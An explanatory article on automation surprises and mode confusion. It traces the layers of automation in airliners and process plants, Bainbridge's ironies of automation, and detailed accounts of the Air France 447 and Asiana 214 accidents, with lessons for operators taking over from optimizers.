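# Automation surprises and mode confusion in aviation, and what they teach about taking over a plant from an optimizer

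## What does it mean to take over from automation, in a cockpit and in a plant?

An automation surprise occurs when an automatic system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. A frequent cause is mode confusion, in which a person acts on a false belief about the setting the system is in. Most of the research on both comes from aviation, where crews have several times lost control of a sound aircraft just after the automation disconnected or did something they had not foreseen. Much like airline pilots in cruise, operators of refineries, chemical works and large cooling plants watch automatic controllers and have to step in when the controllers stop or go wrong. Some of those controllers also optimize, moving the process towards the operating point that costs least or earns most, where the operators may never have run the plant by hand.

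In a takeover, a person starts working out the control movements that a machine had been working out. A driver who brakes out of cruise control chooses a takeover, while a pilot whose autopilot disconnects after a sensor fault does not. In either case, responsibility for the outcome stays where it was. *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance to airlines, holds that pilots are responsible for the aircraft's path at all times, with the autopilot on or off. Ranjan and Kaisare note in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* that control room operators are likewise answerable for the plant whatever the controllers are doing. How much of the control work the person has to take on depends on which layer of automation has stopped.

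### The layers on an airliner

The lowest layer of automation is easy to overlook because it works even when a pilot is flying by hand. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, which includes nearly all newer Airbus types and the Boeing 777 and 787, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called a control law. *Flight Control Laws*, a page of the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the Airbus version. Under "normal law", an aircraft with the sidestick in neutral stays in level flight, and the pilot doesn't need to retrim when the speed changes. Normal law also keeps the aircraft inside its operating envelope, the range of conditions within which a crew can safely control it. It caps the bank angle at 67 degrees and the nose-up attitude at 30. However far back the pilot pulls the stick, it also limits the angle of attack, the angle at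 which the wing meets the air, because beyond a certain angle the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

Faults in computers or sensors can switch the aircraft to a simpler control law. Airbus's "alternate law" drops the automatic stall protection and leaves an audible warning, so the pilot has to recover. In "direct law" the surfaces follow the stick, every protection is gone, and the pilot trims by hand. Boeing instead designed the 777's protections to make the controls heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still go past it.

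The autopilot, which steers the aircraft, and the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, sit above the control law. The flight management system sits above both. It is a computer that can guide the aircraft from takeoff through landing once the pilots have entered a route and targets. The layers overlap a good deal. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways for a crew to change altitude, at different levels of automation.

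### The layers in a plant

A basic control loop reads one measurement, such as the level in a tank, and adjusts one valve to hold that measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. A large plant has hundreds of these loops. Model predictive control (MPC) works above them, using a model to forecast how the process will respond and moving several inputs together. In the simulated plant that Ranjan and Kaisare built for studying operators, two reactors and a separator make a product that turns into an unwanted by-product at high temperatures. The MPC controller calculates the temperatures that should give the right composition and sends them as setpoints to the temperature loops, which adjust the heating and cooling.

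Much of the profit in MPC comes from running close to constraints, the limits that control has to respect. In *Switching off*, process control consultant Howard Boder compares this to cruise control, where a driver whose speed hardly varies can set 69 mph on a 70 mph road. Likewise, a controller that damps swings in pressure or temperature can move the average nearer to a constraint. This shrinks the margin, the distance between the present state and the nearest limit.

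An economic optimizer chooses which constraints to push the plant towards. It may be a calculation inside the MPC controller or a separate program above several controllers. Boder describes an oil refinery where one optimizer ran above the controllers for a cracking reactor, its regenerator and a series of distillation units.

A learned optimizer does similar work, but its behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules or an explicit model. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks took in readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would change energy use. The system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints, and a local control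 system checked the choice before acting on it. In winter it began producing colder water than normal, which surprised the people who ran the cooling. Google had deliberately limited it to a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the savings. Learned control has since been used in chemical production too, at ENEOS Materials in Japan.

The safety shutdown system is separate from all this, usually with its own sensors and logic. When a variable crosses a dangerous limit, the system trips the equipment, that is, stops it in a state the designers judged safe.

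| Layer that stops | What controls next |
|---|---|
| Aircraft: flight management system | Autopilot and autothrottle, on targets that the pilots select |
| Aircraft: autopilot or autothrottle | A pilot, through whichever control law is active |
| Aircraft: normal control law | A simpler law with fewer protections |
| Plant: economic optimizer | MPC, on targets and limits that people set |
| Plant: learned optimizer | In Google's case, on-site rules |
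| Plant: MPC | An operator, who moves setpoints while the basic loops keep running |
| Plant: basic loop | An operator, who positions the valve |
| Plant: safety shutdown system | Often a trip, because many designs treat their own failure as a reason to stop |

"Manual control" therefore covers two different jobs. A pilot flying by hand corrects the aircraft's attitude from second to second. A plant operator "in manual" may be changing a few setpoints while hundreds of control loops keep running automatically. In the Google system, a person might not have to take over at all, because a breach of the safety constraints triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time.

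An aircraft's layers of automation can also fail together. On the Airbus A330, according to SKYbrary, faults in two of the units that supply air data put the aircraft into alternate law, and some of the failures that cause this also disconnect the autopilot. The crew of Air France 447, an A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, lost the autopilot and the stall protection at almost the same moment. A plant operator, however, can take over gradually. At Boder's refinery, the operators kept tightening the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimizer had almost nothing left to adjust. By then they were mostly running the unit by setpoint again, whether or not the optimizer was switched on.

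### Modes, surprise and startle

A mode is a setting of an automatic system that determines which variables it controls and how it responds to inputs. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives a harmless example of mode confusion, in which someone presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit equivalent. On one airliner, pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display, where a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as a descent of 2.5 degrees. Pilots can tell them apart only by checking a separate mode indication.

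Early research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until the user acted. Cockpit automation can change mode on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having touched anything recently. The crew of Asiana 214, which struck the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, was mistaken in this way about the autothrottle.

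Automation surprise is a broader term than mode confusion. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, give the example of an aircraft that flies through its target altitude without levelling off. They found that crews usually notice the problem from what the aircraft does, and seldom from the displays that show what the automation is set to do, so they lose some of the time they have to recover. They considered such surprises most likely when the system acts without an instruction just beforehand, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

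MPC constantly meets the first condition, and it can surprise people even when it works as its engineers intended. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the general hazard as a system taking the right action for the world in its model when the real world is different. An MPC controller contains an explicit model of the plant, which becomes less accurate as feed rates and equipment change.

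Surprise, in the ordinary sense, is noticing a mismatch between what is happening and what one expected. Startle is a fast, involuntary stress reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Landman and colleagues point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that either can occur alone. A pilot who finds that the speed has slowly drifted from its target may be surprised but calm, and a loud bang can startle someone who knew it was coming.

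The vocabulary owes a lot to Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami. For *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots liked the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. The study recorded pilots' opinions and experience, so it cannot show how often the automation surprised them. Wiener also summarized the questions pilots kept asking about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who continued the work in simulators, added a fourth question, about how the crew had got into that mode. With Charles Billings, they gathered the research into a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (1997).

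### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential argument about takeover is older than these studies. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is chiefly about the process industries and takes some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, ran no experiment for the paper and based the argument on other people's studies and on reasoning about the operator's job.

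When a designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them to suit human abilities. The operator also has to monitor the automation, and take over or call for help when it fails.

Taking over requires a skill that monitoring does not exercise. Experienced operators change a process from one level to another in a few smooth moves, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a controller may now perform like a novice. An operator who sees the process swing also cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a bad one. And the operator is probably taking over because something is wrong, which calls for more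 skill than usual. Aviation has since seen signs of the same decline. The FAA reports that airline pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of the flight, mostly takeoff and landing, and it lists the loss of manual skill as a potential vulnerability. This loss probably matters less in a plant whose basic loops keep running, because the loops still make the fine adjustments.

Operators' knowledge of a process also fades, because they learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

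Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought that close monitoring would not keep the operator prepared. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. More fundamentally, the controller makes these decisions better and faster than a person, which is why the company installed it, so the operator cannot check them as they happen.

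The controller may also hide the trouble. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak. The level loop opens the inlet valve a little further and the level stays flat, so an operator watching it sees nothing wrong. The level starts to fall only when the valve is fully open and the loop can no longer compensate. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and proposed that automatic systems should monitor their own variables for unusual movements and should fail obviously. An autopilot that holds altitude while ice builds up on the wings hides trouble in the same way.

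The most reliable automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. This runs against the usual business case for automation.

Bainbridge had used examples from the cockpit to discuss the plant. In a 1990 conference talk, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener said that the cockpit findings "probably apply equally" to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing. The slides listed Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal beside accidents at sea and in the military, but did not compare how those accidents happened.

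That comparison matters because accidents in one field can guide another only where both share the mechanism that caused them. Camouflage fairly clearly occurs in both, since a feedback loop compensates for a fault in much the same way whether it moves an elevator or a valve. It is harder to find a plant equivalent for the loss of stall protection at the moment of takeover. A plant has no wing to stall, so the equivalent would have to be something that can go wrong as quickly while the operator knows as little about the plant's state.

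## Why did the crew of Air France 447 lose control after the autopilot disconnected?

French air accident investigators concluded that the pilot flying Air France 447 raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and that nobody in the cockpit ever identified the stall. The flight had left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Nearly four hours later, over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after that. The engines worked normally and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout. The investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), is the most detailed account of the accident and draws on the flight recorders, which search teams took almost two years to find and recover.

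### What the copilots inherited

An airliner works out its airspeed from Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Heaters keep the tubes clear, but near tropical storm clouds ice crystals can collect in them faster than the heaters can melt them. The measured pressure then drops and the indicated speed falls sharply. In the BEA's example, an A330 at 35,000 feet that should show 272 knots shows 97 when a probe is blocked. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

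The A330 has three airspeed systems. At 2 h 10 min 05 UTC their readings stopped agreeing, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls from normal law to alternate law, which has no automatic stall protection. The autothrust disconnected about five seconds later. The fault that started the emergency lasted about a minute. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the right-hand display for at most 61.

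Just before the autopilot disconnected, the crew had selected a slightly lower speed, Mach 0.80 (80% of the speed of sound), and the autothrust had reduced power to slow the aircraft. The engine fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed, a measure called N1, but level flight needed 95%. Normally the autothrust would have restored the power. When it disconnected, a function called thrust lock held the engines at the existing setting until a pilot moved the levers, 18 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

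The aircraft was also close to the top of its operating envelope. In level flight the lift has to equal the weight, a balance that the BEA writes as

mg = K · Ps · CL · M²

where m is the aircraft's mass, g is gravity, K is a constant for the aircraft type, Ps is the pressure of the surrounding air and M is the Mach number. CL is the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. Ps falls when an aircraft climbs and M falls when it slows down, and in both cases the angle of attack has to increase to keep the two sides equal. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, which corresponds to a margin of roughly 40 knots. The BEA calculated that the flight management system's recommended maximum altitude was between 37,200 and 37,600 feet, little more than 2,000 feet above the crew.

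In alternate law, the stick moved the roll control surfaces directly, so a pilot had to keep the wings level. In pitch, the aircraft still held its flight path when nobody touched the stick, much as it does in normal law. In a conventional airliner, the pilot has to pull back more and more to hold altitude as the speed falls, and so can feel the stall coming. An A330 in alternate law can slow all the way to the stall with the stick in neutral, so its pilots don't get that cue. The displays had also lost the markings that show the minimum safe speed.

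The captain had left for a scheduled rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so two copilots took over. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The pilot monitoring, in the left seat, was 37 and had 4,479. The captain had nonetheless treated the pilot flying as relief captain, without saying so in front of both copilots. The pilot flying had suggested climbing several times and was uneasy about the storm zone ahead, but the captain left no instructions for it.

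Neither copilot had trained in hand flying at high altitude. Both had practiced handling a loss of airspeed readings in the simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without failure messages. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise involved little or no surprise.

### The 46 seconds before the sustained stall warning

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls and corrected with large sideways stick movements, roughly from stop to stop, which kept the aircraft rocking. He also pulled back on the stick, raising the nose from about 2.5 degrees to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute.

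To find out how much of this came from the weather, the BEA ran a model of the aircraft with the recorded stick movements and a reconstruction of the gusts. The model is valid only up to the edge of the stall, but that covers this period. The BEA attributed the climb mainly to the stick movements. With no input, the aircraft would have kept rolling gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little, so only the roll needed correcting.

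The engines could not have sustained such a climb at that altitude, so the aircraft lost speed as it climbed. If thrust had equaled drag, an aircraft gaining height h would have slowed from v₁ to v₂ according to v₂² = v₁² − 2gh. The A330's true airspeed was about 460 knots (the displayed airspeed is lower because thin air exerts less pressure on the probe), and a climb of 3,000 feet would have reduced it to about 380. The actual loss was larger because the engines began below the power needed for level flight and drag grew as the angle of attack increased.

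The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", sounded twice for less than a second, five and eight seconds after the disconnection. It should have lasted longer. The angle of attack that triggers it depends on the Mach number, and the BEA thinks the blocked probes briefly made all three Mach readings so low that the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees, which cut the warning short. The monitoring pilot asked what the sound was, and the pilot flying barely changed his inputs.

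Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot correctly called out that they had lost the speeds, and the pilot flying said much the same. Neither copilot called for Air France's procedure for this situation, "IAS douteuse" (doubtful indicated airspeed). Pilots who follow it switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors and set a known combination of nose attitude and engine power, which keeps the aircraft safe without a speed reading.

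The monitoring pilot instead read aloud from the ECAM, the central screen that lists faults and the actions to take. It showed consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust and the change to alternate law, but no message reported the airspeed disagreement that had caused this change. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the main danger was flying too fast.

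The BEA thinks their training made it harder to recognize that the procedure applied. In the simulator, the speeds had gone wrong without any messages, so a screen full of messages may have looked like a different, more complicated failure. Air France also reserved the emergency actions for when the problem "dangerously affected" the flight. Pilots tended to associate that condition with nearby terrain, which was no concern at 35,000 feet.

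The noise in the cockpit made things worse. A musical chord sounded to alert the crew that the aircraft was leaving its selected altitude. It was audible for 34 of the 46 seconds, and nobody silenced it. One pilot cancelled an amber caution light, but the button that would have stopped the chord was next to that light and unlit.

For a few seconds the crew came close to recovering. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, requests the BEA judged imprecise but good enough for the moment. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose. By 44 seconds after the disconnection, the pitch was a little above 6 degrees, the roll was under control, and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. But the aircraft was still climbing and had already lost about 50 knots.

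The monitoring pilot then returned to the diagnosis. He switched the right-hand display to the third airspeed system, which was still blocked, just before that display's own source recovered. The pilot flying therefore saw a false speed for longer. The monitoring pilot also began calling the captain. At 46 seconds, near 37,500 feet, the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds.

### How much does startle explain?

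Several things could plausibly have prompted the first pull on the stick. The nose had dropped about 2 degrees in turbulence just before the autopilot disconnected. The blocked probes also lowered the displayed altitude by about 300 feet and made the instruments show a descent of about 600 feet per minute. A pilot who believed those readings might well have pulled back a little. The BEA attributes the excessive size of the pull to startle and emotional shock, made worse by the lack of practice at high altitude and an unfamiliar control law. It considers surprise in the first few seconds a normal reaction for any crew.

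It does not extend that explanation to the nose-up inputs that followed. The investigators ruled out two physical causes for them. Marks on the recovered seat showed that the pilot flying was sitting in a suitable position, and the control check before takeoff showed that his sideways inputs did not also pull the stick back.

The BEA gave several possible explanations and did not choose between them. The pilot flying may have been focused on the roll, the speed or the messages. He may have been carrying out, more or less consciously, the climb he had wanted before the emergency, or he may have been drawn to the clear sky above, since the aircraft was near the top of the cloud layer. He may also have been too overloaded to fly accurately, and turbulence may have masked the effect of his inputs.

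The investigators inferred startle from the pilots' control movements and voices, with no measurement of stress and no surviving pilot to interview. Experiments can show how startle affects trained pilots in general, but they cannot settle why this pilot kept pulling back on the stick.

The other copilot had no easy way to find out either. The pilot flying never said what altitude or nose attitude he was aiming for, and on the A330 one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving the sidestick. They were also in cloud at night, so they could not see from the horizon that the nose was too high.

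### Why did nobody recognize the stall?

When the sustained stall warning began, the angle of attack was about 6 degrees. Two seconds later the aircraft started to vibrate, probably because of disturbed airflow over the wing (buffet). Lowering the nose would have brought the aircraft back inside its flight envelope, but the pilot flying set maximum thrust and pulled back on the stick.

The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16 degrees and then began to fall. The movable tailplane, which trims the aircraft, had meanwhile started to move from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. By the time the captain returned, 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had fallen back to about 35,000 feet. Within seconds the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the descent rate was about 10,000 feet per minute.

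Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning or the buffet. They may not have noticed the warning, and the BEA cites research in which people under heavy visual workload miss rare alarms. But the pilot flying applied maximum thrust, which was part of the stall procedure he had learned, and this suggests that he did hear it. At high altitude the engines have little power in reserve, so thrust alone could not restore the speed. He may also have remembered a pitch attitude of 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning at takeoff.

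The flight director probably encouraged the pilot at the controls to keep the nose up. It draws two green bars on the main display, and a pilot follows the automation's calculated path by keeping the aircraft symbol on them. The bars vanished when the measured airspeeds disagreed. They came back on their own whenever two of the airspeeds matched, but an autopilot or autothrust stays off until a pilot presses a button.

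When the flight director bars returned after a longer gap, their mode had changed from holding an altitude, as before the emergency, to holding a vertical speed, first 6,000 feet per minute upwards and then 1,400. The display showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. During the stall, the aircraft symbol stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it.

The BEA thinks the pilot flying was probably trying to follow the flight director bar, perhaps believing it would take him back to cruise altitude. If so, this was mode confusion. The evidence for the bars' position is fairly good, although the investigators had to calculate it because the recorder stored only whether the bars were showing. The idea that he was following them is a guess based on how closely the two lines match. Switching off the flight directors, as the airspeed procedure required, would have removed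 the bars.

The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. About 51 seconds after the sustained warning began, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and soon afterwards tried to extend the speedbrakes. This explanation has the best evidence of any, since both his words and his actions support it.

The pilot had several reasons to think the aircraft was flying too fast. The airflow was loud, and the arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead had shown the aircraft accelerating around the time the stall warning started, because a thawing probe had made the speed reading jump. Pilots also learned to fear overspeed, and training material linked it with buffet, but on an A330 buffet occurs only on the approach to a stall. Airbus had told airlines in December 2008 that crews could mistake a low-speed stall for high-speed buffet,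 but had not mentioned that its fly-by-wire aircraft do not have high-speed buffet.

The pilot flying might also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which is true in normal law. The monitoring pilot had read out the change to alternate law, but his colleague may not have understood what it meant. The BEA bases this explanation on how common the belief was, not on anything the pilot flying said or did. Airbus's training manual had stated that the protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes.

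Later in the fall, the stall warning became misleading. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so to prevent false warnings, the A330's computers treat their readings as invalid when all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. The falling aircraft met the air at such a steep angle that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the stall was at its deepest. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he then pulled back on the stick and the warning stopped.

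The intermittent stall warning helps explain why the captain missed the stall, but it cannot explain how the stall began, because it had sounded without a break for the first 54 seconds. When the captain returned to the cockpit, two alarms were cutting in and out, and the two copilots said they had lost control and had tried everything. The plane was close to the altitude it had been at when he left. He had not seen it climb, and there was no time to ask about it.

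All three displayed speeds agreed again, at 185 knots, about a minute after the disconnection and half a minute before the captain returned to the cockpit. The BEA thought that by the time he could have worked out what had happened, recovery was doubtful even for a determined crew that understood the situation.

### How other crews handled the same fault

The BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which A330s or A340s of five airlines had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. All of them ended safely, although their crews behaved in some respects much like the crew of Air France 447.

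| | 13 earlier flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnected on all 13; every crew later regained it | Disconnected; the crew never regained it |
| Flight controls | Changed to alternate law on all 13, temporarily on one | Changed to alternate law until impact |
| Stall warning | Sounded on nine | Sounded briefly, then for 54 seconds, then intermittently |
| Unreliable-airspeed procedure | No sign that any crew used it | Not used |
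| Altitude | Within about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then fell into the sea |
| Operating envelope | Never left | Left within a minute |

On the other flights, the pilot flying gave priority to the flight path and either held a normal cruise attitude or descended to gain margin. None of those crews used the unreliable airspeed procedure either, so its omission cannot explain why only Flight 447 crashed. Four of the 13 crews had not even identified the problem as unreliable airspeed.

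Doubts about the stall warning were also common. In a separate set of reports and statements covering 17 events, two of which were also among the 13 flights, many crews found the warning surprising and tended to think it inconsistent with the situation. They had some reason to doubt it, because on all but one of the nine flights where it sounded, turbulence had briefly pushed an aircraft in alternate law past the threshold, with no distinct control input from the pilots. The BEA accepted that such a warning does not call for an immediate reaction as long as the speed, attitude and thrust stay normal. On Air France 447, doubting the warning became dangerous once the pilot flying had raised the nose.

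Thirteen safe flights and one crash do not give a failure rate, because the BEA included only flights for which it had both crew reports and recorded data, and left out several others it knew of. The sample also omits an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, for which no crew report was available. When its autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them to the stop. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed forward strongly.

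Over four minutes the TAM aircraft reached 13 degrees nose-up and an angle of attack of 10 degrees, though its altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The crew of Air France 447 was therefore not the only one to pull up abruptly. Unlike the Air France pilot, the TAM pilots lowered the nose when the warning sounded.

The safe outcomes of earlier flights made the fault look less serious than it was. Airbus, Air France and the European regulator EASA all knew that ice crystals could block the probes. Airbus and Air France had decided to fit a different model, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. EASA had decided not to make the change compulsory. Since there was a procedure and the earlier flights had not strayed far from their paths, all three considered the risk under control. They did not notice that crews were not using the procedure. The BEA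 lists this among the factors behind the accident, along with the lack of high-altitude training and of a clear message about the airspeeds.

### The court rulings

The BEA investigates only to improve safety and does not assign blame. French courts have reached opposite conclusions about blame. In April 2023, a lower court cleared Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but that there was no indisputable causal link between those errors and the accident. Paris prosecutors appealed.

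On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible for the crash" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). France's main airline pilots' union welcomed the decision in SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

The ruling need not contradict the BEA's account, in which the pilot's inputs caused the stall, because a court can hold a company responsible for a pilot's mistake, for instance if the company knew of a danger and did not prepare its crews for it. The BEA's evidence best supports blaming poor preparation for the crew's failure to use the procedure and believe the warning, since other crews had reacted in the same way. It supports that argument less well for the sustained climb, which none of the 13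 other crews had made. But the pilot had never trained to fly by hand at that altitude, and the BEA could not say why he kept pulling. This leaves room for disagreement over how much of the crash to attribute to him and how much to the companies.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicted the 2023 acquittal and a 2019 order by investigating judges dismissing the case. The appeals appeared to be pending in early December 2026, so the convictions are not yet final.

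## How do pilots lose track of what the automation is doing, as on Asiana 214?

On Asiana 214 the autothrottle stopped controlling the aircraft's speed, and the only direct sign was the word HOLD on a display. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it, whereas both copilots on Air France 447 knew at once that they had to fly when the autopilot disconnected. The Asiana pilots flew a working Boeing 777 towards San Francisco in clear weather, expecting the autothrottle to maintain the speed, until the aircraft was too slow and too low to climb away.

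### The approach to San Francisco

Asiana 214 was arriving from Seoul on 6 July 2013 with 307 people on board when it hit the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, retells the approach from the full report, with heights and speeds.

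The pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flying hours, but he was still training on the 777 and had only 33.5 hours in it. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours on the type and was instructing for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The runway's glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct descent path, was out of service that day. Outside the simulator, the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope, and NTSB's *Operational Factors* records that he felt stressed about doing so.

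The approach went wrong gradually. Air traffic control asked the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, so the pilot flying reduced the selected speed from 210 knots. The autopilot was in FLCH SPD (flight level change speed), a mode that holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. It raised the nose to slow the aircraft, the descent flattened to 300 feet per minute, and the 777 drifted above the normal 3-degree path. The autothrottle was already in HOLD, which did no harm at this stage because the autopilot was controlling the speed.

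The pilot flying then chose a mode that holds a set rate of descent and put the autothrottle into speed mode, in which it moves the thrust levers to hold the selected speed. He set a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, which was too low. The instructor remarked on the aircraft's height when it was about 900 feet above the path. The pilot flying increased the rate to 1,500 feet per minute but soon went back to 1,000, and the aircraft was still 450 feet too high 5.4 miles from the runway. At about this point he set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing and climb.

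To descend faster, the pilot selected FLCH SPD again. He expected it to reduce thrust and steepen the descent, but this mode flies the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was now above it. The nose came up and the thrust levers moved forward. William Bramble, an NTSB investigator, thinks the pilot had forgotten that he had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

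The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors don't drive the levers, so the thrust stays where the pilot leaves it, which here was idle.

The display in front of each pilot marked the mode change for ten seconds. Asiana required pilots to call out the modes they selected, but the pilot flying had not called out FLCH SPD, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. Lacagnina quotes the NTSB as calling the missed change "not surprising", since research shows that pilots often overlook mode changes they don't expect.

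The crew then nearly fixed the problem by accident. When the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the 777's autothrottle returns to speed mode, which would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off on some approaches and then turning one back on. The instructor loosely followed this habit, but the two switches were never off at the same time, so the autothrottle did not return to speed mode. Boeing's manuals did not mention this way of resetting the autothrottle.

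At 500 feet, the height at which Asiana's crews had to decide whether an approach was stable, the speed was right, at 137 knots, and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path. But the speed was still dropping. The engines were at 24% N1 instead of about 56%, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing but continued, as crews do in about 97% of unstable approaches, according to industry figures that the NTSB cited.

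The speed fell below 137 knots, and nobody pushed the thrust levers forward for another 28 seconds. When the instructor said "It's low", the pilot flying apparently thought he meant the height and pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. The instructor added power below 100 feet. The stall warning came at 103 knots and 39 feet, and about three seconds later the aircraft hit the seawall. According to Jim Moore of the pilots' association AOPA, starting the go-around nine seconds sooner might have prevented the crash.

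The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor the speed adequately, and they started the go-around too late. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and the autopilot flight director as a contributing factor because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, making a mode error more likely. The other contributing factors were nonstandard communication, poor training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

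Asiana criticized the design of the autothrottle, while Boeing pointed to the finding that the pilots' actions had stopped the autothrottle from resuming speed control, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014). Both positions can be right, because a pilot can cause a mode change that the design makes easy to misunderstand.

### What did the pilot flying believe?

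The pilot flying told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working". He expected it to resume controlling the speed after he moved the levers, and to switch itself on if the speed fell too low.

His belief about low speed was nearly right. The 777 has a feature pilots call "wakeup", which engages the autothrottle once the speed has been below a minimum for one second. With the flaps set for landing, that minimum is 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. Roger Cox, who investigated the accident with Bramble, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that wakeup would have restored 137 knots. He calls its absence in HOLD an "automation exception". Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle.

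The crew would have had more protection with the autothrottle off. An NTSB board member, writing for Informa Markets, pointed out that the autothrottle will wake up if it is completely disconnected but not if it is still connected and in HOLD.

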